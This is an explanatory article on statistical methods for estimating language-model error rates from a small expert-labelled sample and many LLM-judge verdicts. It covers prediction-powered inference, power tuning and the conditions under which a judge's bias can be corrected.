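# Estimating error rates from a few expert labels and many model judgments

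## Why not simply average the judge's verdicts, or the experts' labels?

Developers of language models often need to know how often a model's answers are wrong. Open-ended work, such as written feedback on a student's program, has no answer key, so a qualified person has to read each answer. Many developers now give this job to a second language model. Researchers call the practice LLM-as-a-judge, and the grading model a judge. A judge can grade every output at little cost, but it makes systematic mistakes. Experts are more trusted but can grade only a few outputs. Statisticians have several methods for combining the two kinds of grade into one error rate with a valid margin of error.

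Expert time is scarce. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, estimate that human graders spent about 200 hours on the feedback that five models wrote for 366 student programs. According to *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), one long-form exam in a large course takes hundreds of grader-hours. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the resulting choice between an imprecise estimate from a few human labels and a biased one from many judge verdicts.

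### An example with 200 expert labels

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers from a model, can afford 200 expert labels, and wants to estimate the share of answers that experts would call wrong. This share is the target. (Strictly, the target is the share in the whole stream the 10,000 answers came from, but with so many answers the two shares very probably differ by less than a percentage point.) *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human labels measure a judge's agreement with the annotator, not with the truth, so "wrong" here means wrong in the experts' opinion.

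The judge reads all 10,000 answers, the judged pool (N = 10,000), and flags 1,200 of them as wrong, or 12%. The developer then draws a separate 200 answers from the same stream by simple random sampling, which gives every possible set of 200 answers the same chance of selection. Both the experts and the judge grade this labelled sample (n = 200). Write Y = 1 when the experts call an answer wrong and Y = 0 when they accept it, and write F for the judge's verdict on the same scale. The invented results are these:

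| | Judge flags it (F = 1) | Judge passes it (F = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it wrong (Y = 1) | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Experts accept it (Y = 0) | 4 | 160 | 164 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The judge accepts 14 answers that the experts call wrong and rejects 4 that they call right. They agree on the other 182 answers, 91% of the sample.

### Averaging the experts' labels

The simplest method is to ignore the judge and average the experts' labels. The experts called 36 of 200 answers wrong, so the estimated error rate is 18%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls this the classical approach.

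Another random sample of 200 would have given a slightly different figure. If the developer repeated the draw thousands of times, the bias of the method would be the difference between the average estimate and the target. Under random sampling the classical estimate has no bias, because its errors above and below the target average to zero. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter, as their average squared distance from their own mean. Its square root is the standard error, which is in the same units as the estimate. For a share p from n labels, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.18 × 0.82/200), or about 2.7 percentage points.

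A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives 18% plus or minus 5.3 points, or 12.7% to 23.3%. The 95% is the intended coverage, meaning that over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the target. This formula is an approximation that works poorly for small samples. For shares from fewer than about 100 items, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson score interval instead. With 200 labels the choice matters little, since the Wilson interval runs from 13.3% to 23.9%.

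The classical estimate's interval is too wide to guide some decisions. It includes error rates of both 13% and 23%, and a developer might release a model with the first rate but hold back one with the second. Adding labels narrows the interval slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Halving the margin takes 800 labels, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 5,700.

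### Averaging the judge's verdicts

The other simple option is to ignore the experts and report the judge's 12%. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the imputation approach, since it treats predictions as if they were trusted measurements. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) states that researchers commonly report raw judge outputs without a correction or a confidence interval.

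The average of F estimates how often the judge flags an answer, but the developer wants to know how often experts would call one wrong. For the judge's rate, the same formula with p = 0.12 and 10,000 verdicts gives a far smaller standard error, about 0.3 points, and an interval from 11.4% to 12.6%. In the labelled sample, however, the judge flagged 13% of answers and the experts 18%, so the judge's rate was about 5 points too low. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if misses and false alarms were equally common, 18 disagreements would split as unevenly as 14 to 4 only about 3% of the time.

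The size of the shortfall is uncertain by roughly 4 points either way. Still, a bias near 5 points is about 15 times the standard error of the judge's average. If the developer repeatedly drew pools of 10,000 answers and computed the judge's 95% interval for each, almost none of the intervals would contain the target. A larger pool makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 100,000 verdicts, it would extend only about 0.2 points on each side of 12%.

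Asking the same judge several times does not help much either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes among repeated verdicts from one small model on a test of paired answers. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A judge that gets an item wrong tends to get it wrong again, so extra votes add little information.

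Chen and colleagues measured the effect on real data, using comparisons between pairs of chatbots in which people had already picked the better reply. They had two judge models pick as well, and computed 90% confidence intervals for each chatbot's win rate over 1,000 random splits of the data. In one comparison, the errors of the judge GPT-5.2 offset each other by chance, and the uncorrected interval almost always contained the human win rate. For the judge GPT-4o-mini on the same pair of chatbots, the interval contained the human win rate in 0% of the splits. The figure was also 0% for both judges on another pair. Without human labels, we can't tell from the raw verdicts whether a judge's errors cancel.

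### Why high agreement does not remove the bias

An agreement rate of 91% sounds like a reason to trust the judge's average. The arithmetic shows why it is not. Agreement depends on the *sum* of the misses and the false alarms, here 14 + 4 = 18 answers, or 9% of the sample. The bias depends on their *difference*:

bias of the judge's average = share of false alarms − share of misses = 2% − 7% = −5 points.

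A judge that agrees with the experts 91% of the time can have any bias from −9 points, if all its errors are misses, to +9 points, if all are false alarms. The bias is zero only if misses and false alarms are equally frequent.

That balance also shifts with the quality of the model under test. The judge in the example misses 39% of the wrong answers (14 of 36) and falsely flags 2.4% of the acceptable ones (4 of 164). It overstates the error rate of a model with few wrong answers, because its false flags outnumber its misses, and understates the error rate of a model with many. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the single true error rate at which the two effects cancel. It is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, which here is 0.024/(0.024 + 0.389), or about 6%. At any other true error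 rate this judge's average is biased, and the bias grows with the distance from 6%. At a true rate of 30%, the judge would report about 20%. If a developer then reduced the true rate to 18%, the judge's figure would fall only to 13%, showing an improvement of 7 points instead of 12.

A judge can agree with experts on most items and still miss most of the bad ones. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. These models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well catch more, but judges can still be lenient. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026),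 an automated judge came almost as close to the human graders as they came to one another, but its scores were on average 6.4 percentage points higher than theirs. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges were less biased, but not free of bias. One of their better judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers.

More refined measures of agreement have the same problem. Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. For the example it is 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on the usual scale. Arawjo describes a real case with the same value, on a version of kappa for graded scores. A panel of six judge models scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics. A standard significance test on the panel's scores found that quality differed between topics, with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that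 data this uneven would turn up about twice in 10,000 tries if there were no real difference. Trained human raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The test had detected the panel's bias in marking one topic up and another down.

Correlation has the same limit. It measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is 0.67 between F and Y in the example. A judge that added one point to every essay score would correlate perfectly with the experts, but its average would be one point too high. If the bias is removed, verdicts that correlate with the experts' labels are still informative about the 10,000 answers that no expert has read.

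### What a correction requires

The developer can estimate the judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with the experts' on the labelled sample, then subtract that bias from the judge's average on the pool. This works only if the judge's errors in the labelled sample are representative of its errors in the pool, which imposes two requirements.

One is that the labelled answers are chosen at random. If the developer sent the experts the answers that users had complained about, the sample would contain too many wrong answers and probably too many of the judge's misses, so the estimated bias would not apply to the pool. Labels left over from an earlier model carry a similar risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges systematically overrate models less accurate than themselves, since a judge passes a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. The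 paper recommends checking every pairing of model and judge separately against trusted answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates on one agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) do not generally hold for another, and recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities.

The other requirement is that the same judge, with the same prompt and settings, grades both sets. Even a routine update to the judge can break this requirement. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept the prompts and a pool of research proposals fixed and changed only the version of the judge. One model became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Another, Mistral-Small, gave 93% of the proposals an identical score after the update. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, adding a short preamble to the prompt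 that told the grader to be strict raised the average error of 14 of 17 openly available models to at least 8 points on a 35-point exam, where two human graders differed by 2.6. Milder edits have smaller effects. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge that had to give its reasons before its verdict, in a new output format, returned the same verdict as before on 275 of 299 conversations (92%). But if most of the other 8% moved in one direction, the shift would exceed the 5-point bias in the example. Yang and colleagues add that the decoding settings, which control the randomness of the output, and the program that extracts the verdict from the judge's text should also stay the same.

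The developer must also settle all of this before looking at the 200 expert labels. If they rewrite the prompt until the judge agrees with those labels, the judge's error rate will be lower in the labelled sample than in the pool, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on separate data, and counts even informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after reading the disagreements, as breaking this rule.

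## How does a small expert sample correct a biased judge?

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed such a correction in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference, or PPI:

PPI estimate = (average of F over the N pool answers) − (average of F − Y over the n labelled answers)

In the running example, the judge flagged 12% of the pool and its average error was 13% − 18% = −5 points, so the estimate is 12% − (−5%) = 17%. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the subtracted term the rectifier. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have known the formula as the difference estimator since the 1970s.

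The same numbers can also be arranged as 18% + (12% − 13%) = 17%. This version starts from the experts' average and adjusts it for chance differences between the labelled sample and the pool. The judge flagged 13% of the sample and 12% of the pool, which suggests that the 200 labelled answers happened to include a few too many bad ones, so the estimate moves down from 18%. The developer uses the judge only to compare the two sets of answers, so the judge's leniency cancels if it is the same for both.

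### Why the judge does not have to be good

The estimate has no bias, however bad the judge is. Write E for the average over repeated samples, so that E[Y] is the target. Then:

E[PPI estimate] = E[F] − E[F − Y]

= E[F] − E[F] + E[Y] = E[Y]

The proof requires the labelled sample to be random, so that the judge's average verdict is the same there as in the pool, apart from chance. It does not require the judge to be accurate. Suppose the judge flagged every answer. The pool average would be 100%, the average error on the labelled sample would be 100% − 18% = 82%, and the estimate would be 100% − 82% = 18%, which is the experts' average. A judge that flipped a coin for each answer would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the expert labels alone.

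Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their intervals are valid for any prediction algorithm and any data distribution, but the labelled sample and the pool must share that distribution. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, objected to machine-learning researchers' loose use of the term "distribution-free" for methods that assume by default that the distribution does not change. She welcomed the paper's extension to some cases where the distribution does change. If only the mix of inputs differs, for example because the labelled sample has too many mathematics questions, the developer can reweight the labelled data to match the pool.

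The proof also assumes that the developer fixed the judge before seeing the labels. In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) study the case where the same labels both train the predictor and correct it, and offer two remedies. In the first, called cross-fitting, the developer splits the labelled sample into parts and measures the predictor's errors on each part after training it only on the other parts. In the second, the developer trains the predictor once on all the labels and increases the estimated variance to account for the reuse.

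### How wide the interval is

The pool and the labelled sample are separate random draws, so the variances of the two averages add, even though the formula subtracts one average from the other. The variance of an average is the variance of a single item divided by the number of items. This gives:

variance of the PPI estimate = Var(F − Y)/n + Var(F)/N

The square root of this quantity is the standard error, and the 95% interval follows from it as before.

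Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, Var(F − Y) is the share of answers on which the judge and experts disagree, minus the square of the judge's bias. In the example, the judge and experts disagree on 9% of the labelled sample and the bias is −5 points, so Var(F − Y) = 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The agreement rate therefore largely determines the precision of the corrected average, even though agreement gave no protection against bias in the judge's raw average.

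The labelled sample contributes 0.0875/200 = 0.00044 to the variance, and the pool contributes 0.12 × 0.88/10,000 = 0.00001. The standard error is the square root of the total, or 2.1 points, which gives an estimate of 17% with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.1 points (12.9% to 21.1%). The expert labels alone gave 18% plus or minus 5.3 points. Adding the judge's labels makes the interval 22% narrower without requiring more expert labels.

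About 98% of the remaining variance comes from the labelled sample, because the developer is averaging the judge's errors over only 200 answers but its verdicts over 10,000. Beyond a certain size, a larger pool is almost worthless. With the same 200 labels, and a judge that still flags 12% of the pool, the margins are:

| Pool size (N) | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1 points |
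| 350 | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.6 points |
| 10,000 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 points |

Doubling the expert labels to 400, by contrast, would reduce the margin at N = 10,000 from 4.1 to 3.0 points. When the pool is smaller than about 350, the corrected interval is wider than the one from the expert labels alone.

These figures assume that the labelled answers are not also in the pool. Many developers draw the labelled sample from the pool and include all the answers in the judge's average. Lee and Kim give a different variance for that design. For an error rate, it is Var(Y)/N + (1/n − 1/N) × Var(F − Y), where N is now the total number of answers. If the 200 labelled answers had come from the 10,000, the margin would still be 4.1 points. The choice matters more for small pools. With 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled answers, the margin is 4.8 points if the judge's average covers all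 400 and 6.1 points if it covers only the unlabelled ones.

ppi_py, the free Python package for the method, uses the formula for separate samples. By default it produces a 90% interval and chooses its own weight for the judge's verdicts, a refinement called power tuning. To reproduce the calculation above, the user has to set the error level to 0.05 and the weight to 1.

### Medians, slopes and other targets

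An error rate is an average of zeros and ones, but a developer may want to estimate a different quantity. Suppose the experts and the judge score each answer from 0 to 10, and the target is the experts' median score. Subtracting the judge's average error from its median score would not work, because a few very large errors can change the average without changing the median.

The developer can instead correct the share of answers at or below each possible score. Suppose the judge scores 40% of the pool at 6 or less. In the labelled sample, the experts score 55% of the answers at 6 or less, and the judge scores 43% in that range. The corrected share is 40% + (55% − 43%) = 52%. The median is the score at which this share reaches 50%, so 6 is a plausible median if the margin of error on the share is more than 2 percentage points. The developer repeats this check for every score, and the plausible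 scores form the confidence interval for the median.

Regression coefficients need their own rectifier. Suppose the developer wants to know how fast the error rate rises with answer length. They fit a line to the judge's verdicts in the pool, fit another to the judge's errors (F − Y) in the labelled sample, and subtract the second slope from the first. If the judge's flags rise by 1 point per 100 words while F − Y falls by 2 points per 100 words, the corrected slope is 3 points per 100 words. A judge that is right on average can still get this slope wrong if it is too strict with short answers and too lenient with long ones.

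Angelopoulos and colleagues cover all these cases with one recipe. A mean, a median and a regression coefficient are each the value that minimises an average loss, meaning a penalty for the distance between a candidate value and the data. Squared distance leads to the mean and absolute distance to the median. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero. The recipe therefore corrects the slope:

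1. For a candidate value, compute the slope of the average loss on the pool, using the judge's verdicts in place of expert labels.
2. Compute the slope on the labelled sample twice, once with the expert labels and once with the judge's verdicts. The difference between them is the rectifier, and the developer adds it to the slope from the pool.
3. Keep the candidate if the corrected slope is within its margin of error of zero.

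For a mean, the slope for one answer is the candidate value minus the label (apart from a constant factor), so the difference in step 2 is the average of F − Y, as before. The recipe works for any convex loss, which is roughly one shaped like a bowl, with no false minimum where the search could get stuck. Logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to other variables, also has a convex loss.

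The rectifier has to match the target even in simple comparisons, so a developer comparing the error rates of models A and B needs a separate rectifier for each model. If the developer applies one rectifier computed from the labelled answers of both, it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, as Mozer shows for the equivalent case of a treatment and a control group. For example, if the judge's rate is 5 points too low for A and 2 points too low for B, the estimated difference is wrong by 3 points, and more expert labels will not reduce that error.

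### What is exact and what is approximate

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate of an error rate is exactly unbiased for any number of labelled answers and any pool size. Their variance formula also holds for any of these sizes. The estimate can still be negative, which is impossible for an error rate. For example, if the judge flagged 1% of the pool and 4% of the labelled sample, but experts flagged only 2% of that sample, the estimate would be −1%.

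For medians and most other targets, the guarantee is weaker. Lee and Kim show that the corrected equation is exactly unbiased, but its solution is generally biased. The solution approaches the target as the samples grow.

The interval is always approximate. The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent items follow a bell curve, and the developer also has to estimate Var(F − Y) from the labelled sample. Both steps need enough data. Arawjo simulated ordinary pass-or-fail evaluations without a judge and found that standard 95% intervals based on the t distribution contained the true rate only 72% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items.

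The Wilson formula does not carry over directly to PPI, because F − Y can take three values (−1, 0 and 1), while each observation behind a simple share takes only two. Precision can also depend on disagreements that a small sample may not contain. With 30 labels, a judge that disagrees with the experts 9% of the time has a 6% chance of showing no disagreement. The developer would then report the judge's biased rate with a margin of error well under one percentage point.

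Other intervals guarantee their coverage at any sample size, but they are wider. The simplest use only the ranges of F (0 to 1) and F − Y (−1 to 1). *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) computes one such bound for the judge's average and another for its average error, then combines them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this type, would widen the example's interval from 17% plus or minus 4.1 points to 17% plus or minus about 22 points. Bounds that also use the observed variance are narrower, but still wider than the usual interval at this sample size.

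*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) uses e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data for each candidate error rate, whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is the true rate. The e-value for the true rate therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so the developer can discard every candidate whose e-value reaches 20 and keep the rest as a 95% interval. The paper fills in missing expert labels with the judge's verdicts and corrects these with expert labels collected at random with known probabilities.

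Some of these intervals, in both papers, remain valid however often the developer checks them. The usual interval is not valid under repeated checking, so a developer who keeps buying labels until it excludes a 20% error rate will too often exclude 20% when that is the true rate.

### What the original experiments found

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data sets in which every item already had a trusted label. They revealed the labels of a random subset, treated the rest as unlabelled, and checked the resulting intervals against the answer from the full data. They repeated this 100 times per data set. Intervals computed by treating the predictions as true missed the full-data answer in every application. The corrected intervals contained it and were narrower than the classical ones.

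The researchers also counted how many labels each method needed to establish a particular conclusion with high probability:

| Conclusion to establish | Labels needed with PPI | Labels needed with the classical method |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical modification of proteins is more common in regions without a fixed structure | 316 | 799 |
| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| The median expression level of a yeast gene is above 5 | 764 | 900 |
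| Part of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |

The savings range from 15% for gene expression to 60% for proteins. The gene-expression test had a pool of about 60,000 sequences, so pool size did not limit the saving. The saving there was probably small because the predictor's errors varied almost as much as the labels did.

Researchers now use the same formula for language models, although none of the predictors above was a language model grading text. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, had one model extract the final answers from other models' replies to travel questions. They checked 5,760 extractions by hand, found 95% to 99% of them correct depending on the task, and used PPI to correct the resulting scores.

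Angelopoulos and colleagues also reported two cases in which PPI did worse than the classical method. When they estimated deforestation with a weaker predictor, PPI needed 40 labels and the classical method needed 35. The first term of PPI's variance explains this result. The classical variance is Var(Y)/n, so even with an unlimited pool, PPI has an advantage only if Var(F − Y) is smaller than Var(Y), meaning that the predictor's errors vary less than the labels. The ratio of 40 to 35 suggests that the variance of the weak predictor's errors was roughly 14% larger than that of the labels.

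The same condition determines how often a judge must agree with the experts to be useful. In the example, Var(Y) is 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.15, so a judge that disagreed with the experts on much more than 15% of the answers would widen the interval. The required agreement rises as errors become rarer. When experts would call only 5% of answers wrong, Var(Y) is only 0.0475, so a judge that agrees with them 95% of the time may add nothing.

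In the other losing case the researchers returned to the protein data but kept only 1,000 unlabelled items. PPI then needed 869 labels and the classical method 652. (The classical figure differs from the 799 in the table, so the comparison is meaningful only within each pair.) Here the second term, Var(F)/N, is responsible. Extra expert labels do not reduce it, so it sets a floor under the variance of the PPI estimate, whereas the classical variance keeps falling as labels accumulate. PPI has the smaller variance only when

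n/N < (Var(Y) − Var(F − Y))/Var(F)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.57, so the pool must be at least 1.8 times as large as the labelled sample. With 869 labels and 1,000 unlabelled proteins, n/N was 0.87, so using the predictions could have been worthwhile only if the predictor was very accurate.

In both cases PPI gave the predictions full weight, which was too much. Power tuning lets the developer reduce that weight, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the tuned estimate can still be worse than the classical one when labels are few.

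## How much weight should the judge's verdicts get?

PPI lowered the experts' 18% by one percentage point because the judge flagged 13% of the labelled sample but only 12% of the pool. That adjustment assumes that each extra flag in the sample came with one extra wrong answer. Experts called 85% of the flagged answers wrong (22 of 26) and 8% of the passed ones (14 of 174). Replacing a passed answer with a flagged one therefore adds about 0.77 wrong answers on average, so an adjustment of about 0.77 points would fit the data better.

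### Control variates

Statisticians made adjustments of this kind long before PPI. Suppose a school wants to know its pupils' average height. It measures 50 of them and already has everyone's shoe size on file. If the 50 pupils have larger feet than the school's average, they are probably taller than average too, so the school should lower its estimate. If height rises by about 3 cm per shoe size and the 50 pupils average half a size above the whole school, the school should subtract about 1.5 cm. Shoe size is a control variate, meaning a quantity that has a known mean and correlates with the one being estimated.

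With Z for the control variate and μ for its known mean, the adjusted estimate is

(average of Y) − λ × (average of Z − μ)

where λ (lambda) is the weight, 3 cm per size in the school's case. For any fixed λ the adjustment averages to zero over repeated samples, so the estimate stays unbiased. Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, describe this as a standard way to reduce variance in simulations, and show that PPI has the same form, with the judge's verdict as Z and a weight of 1.

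No one knows the judge's average verdict exactly, but a large pool estimates it well. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore write the estimate as

PPI++ estimate = (average of Y over the n labelled answers) + λ × (average of F over the N pool answers − average of F over the n labelled answers)

With λ = 0 this is the classical estimate, and with λ = 1 it is PPI. Choosing the λ that minimises the variance is called power tuning, because a narrower interval gives a study more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real difference. Miao, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Assumption-Lean and Data-Adaptive Post-Prediction Inference*, arrived at the same estimator for a mean at about the same time.

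### Deriving the best weight

For a fixed λ, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y)/n + λ² × Var(F) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(Y, F)/n

The first term is the variance of the classical estimate. The second is the variance that the judge's two averages add. The third is the variance that cancels, because a sample with too many wrong answers usually has too many flags too. Cov(Y, F) is the covariance, the average product of the two verdicts' deviations from their means. It is positive when Y and F tend to be high together.

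Plotted against λ, this variance is a parabola. At its lowest point the slope is zero, so λ × Var(F) × (1/n + 1/N) equals Cov(Y, F)/n, which gives

best λ = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(F))

The ratio Cov(Y, F)/Var(F) is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from F. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is the difference between the two shares above, 85% − 8%, or 0.77. The factor 1 + n/N lowers the weight slightly because the pool's average also has some error. Even a perfect judge gets a weight of N/(N + n), as Miao and colleagues point out. With that weight, the estimate is the plain average of all n + N labels.

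Putting the best λ back into the variance gives

smallest variance = Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between Y and F, their covariance divided by the square root of Var(Y) × Var(F).

In the running example, the judge and the experts both call 22 of the 200 answers wrong, so Cov(Y, F) = 0.11 − 0.18 × 0.13 = 0.0866. Var(F) in the labelled sample is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1131, and n/N is 0.02. The best weight is 0.0866/(1.02 × 0.1131), or about 0.75, and the estimate is

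18% + 0.75 × (12% − 13%) = 17.25%

The correlation ρ is 0.67, so ρ² is 0.45 and the variance is 56% of the classical one. The 95% interval is 17.25% plus or minus 4.0 points. The effective sample size is 200/0.56, or about 357, which is the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

PPI with full weight had a margin of 4.1 points and an effective sample size of about 329, so tuning adds the equivalent of 28 labels. The gain is small because the parabola is nearly flat around its minimum. The parabola is also symmetrical, so any weight between zero and twice the best one (1.5 in the example) gives a smaller margin than the classical estimate.

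By the same symmetry, plain PPI is worse than using no judge whenever the best weight is below one half. Miao and colleagues found such a case in genetics. They had measurements of gene activity from 205 brain samples, and predictions from blood for another 465. With PPI, they identified fewer genes whose activity differs between the sexes than they did with the 205 measurements alone.

A simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how the best weight falls as the predictions get worse. The labels had a variance of 1, and each prediction was the label plus random noise. The table applies the formulas above to their three noise levels, assuming an unlimited pool:

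| Standard deviation of the noise | Best λ | Variance with λ = 1, relative to classical | Variance with best λ, relative to classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 400% | 80% |

Tuning matters most for mediocre and bad predictors. In the middle row, plain PPI doesn't reduce the variance, although the same predictions could halve it. In the last row, plain PPI quadruples the variance, while the tuned estimate still reduces it slightly.

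Gains on real evaluations are smaller. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on four sets of human ratings, two of summaries and two of answers with a supporting document. With 300 human labels, intervals were 3% to 14% narrower than the classical ones under plain PPI, and 7% to 21% narrower with power tuning.

### Why correlation matters and agreement does not

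The precision of plain PPI depends mostly on how often the judge and the experts agree. Once the developer tunes the weight, only the correlation between their verdicts matters. Agreement and correlation can differ greatly when failures are rare. Suppose experts would call 1% of the answers wrong, and a judge passes every answer. The judge agrees with the experts 99% of the time, but the share of answers it fails is zero in both the pool and the labelled sample. The difference between those shares is also zero, so the estimate is just the experts' average, whatever the weight.

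Another judge flags every wrong answer but also 2% of the acceptable ones, so it agrees with the experts only 98% of the time. Out of 10,000 answers it flags 298, of which 100 are wrong, so the best weight with a very large pool is 100/298, or about 0.34. At that weight the variance is a third lower than the classical one, and 200 expert labels give about the same precision as 300 would without the judge. At full weight the false alarms would make the variance almost twice the classical one.

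The judge and the experts can use different scales. If the judge grades from 0 to 100 and the experts from 0 to 1, λ also converts the units. λ only multiplies the scores, so reshaping them along a curve is a separate refinement. A judge that reversed every expert verdict would have a correlation of −1 with the experts and, with a weight near −1, would be as useful as a perfect judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow negative weights when estimating a mean, but by default ppi_py raises negative weights to 0 and lowers weights above 1 to 1.

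Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that a more expensive judge does not always give a better estimate. In one experiment, they estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's replies to another's, using two Gemini 2.5 models as judges. The more expensive model, Pro, was not the best single judge at any budget, because its verdicts correlated with the human ones no better than those of the cheaper Flash. In another experiment, a judge checked mathematical proofs for errors, and the researchers cut off its reasoning after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words. Longer reasoning raised the correlation with the correct labels but did not consistently reduce the bias. Correlation matters more than bias for a corrected estimate, because the labelled sample removes the bias.

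### What "never worse than the classical estimate" means

The theorem in *PPI++* covers only the large-sample limit, although the abstract says the intervals always improve on classical ones. If the developer knew the best λ in advance, the variance could not exceed the classical variance at any sample size, because ρ²/(1 + n/N) is never negative, and the two would be equal if ρ were zero. In practice the developer has to estimate λ, usually from the same labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, as n and N grow in a fixed ratio, the estimated λ approaches the best one and the variance approaches its minimum. The theorem guarantees nothing for 50 or 200 labels, so it does not contradict the result of Mani and colleagues for small samples.

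Estimating λ from the same labels also means the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. The version in *PPI++* takes the covariance from the labelled sample but Var(F) from all 10,200 verdicts, which makes the weight 0.80 instead of 0.75. The weight tends to be too large when the sample has too many flags and too small when it has too few. Downward adjustments are therefore larger than upward ones, and the estimate is too low on average. In the example this bias is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 2. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error does. If Var(F) comes from the labelled sample instead, as in the calculation above, the bias almost disappears for yes-or-no verdicts.

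The developer can also remove it entirely by fixing the weight before seeing the labels, for example by estimating the weight from an earlier round of labelling. Cross-fitting, which estimates the weight for each part of the labelled sample from the other parts, also works.

The width of the interval is a poor guide to whether tuning helped, because two unrelated quantities almost always show some correlation in a small sample. Even if the judge's verdicts are random, the expected value of the sample ρ² is 1/(n − 1) for n labels. A useless judge will therefore appear to cut the variance by about 5% on average with 20 labels, and by about 0.5% with 200.

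When a target has several components, the guarantee covers only the sum of their variances. For a regression with five coefficients, PPI++ by default picks the single λ that minimises that sum, so the interval for one coefficient can still be wider than the classical one. Miao and colleagues avoid this by giving each coefficient its own weight. Users of ppi_py can instead tune λ for the one coefficient of interest.

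### Several judges, and weights that differ between answers

A developer with several judges can give each one its own λ. The best weights come from regressing the expert labels on all the judges' verdicts together and dividing each coefficient by 1 + n/N, as before. In the variance formula, ρ² becomes R², the share of the variance in the expert labels that the judges' verdicts jointly explain.

A second judge helps only to the extent that it helps predict the experts' labels in ways the first doesn't. If the developer in the example adds another judge whose correlation with the experts is also 0.67, and the two judges' verdicts have a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size rises from 357 to only about 373. If the correlation between the judges is 0.5, it rises to about 485. Using two versions of the same model may therefore help little more than using one.

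Every judge also adds a weight to estimate. With n labels, the expected R² of k useless judges is k/(n − 1), so ten of them would appear to explain 5% of the variance in 200 labels and more than half of it in 20. Hofer and colleagues found that excessive tuning lowered coverage. With 300 labels, most of their methods reached at least 95% coverage, but those that used the labels both to divide the items into groups and to choose the number of groups reached only 86% to 92%.

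Running every judge on every answer may also waste money. MultiPPI, a method from Cowen-Breen and colleagues, uses each judge's price to choose which judges to run, on how many answers, and with what weights. It relied on the cheapest judges when the budget was small, because many verdicts from a moderately accurate judge were more useful than a few from a better one, and added more expensive judges as the budget grew. In all three of their experiments, it had a lower error than the simpler methods at every budget. The estimate is exactly unbiased if the weights come from separate data, even if they are badly chosen. The researchers instead used the same 250 labels for both the weights and the estimate, and in one experiment the coverage of the 95% intervals was about one percentage point too low at large budgets.

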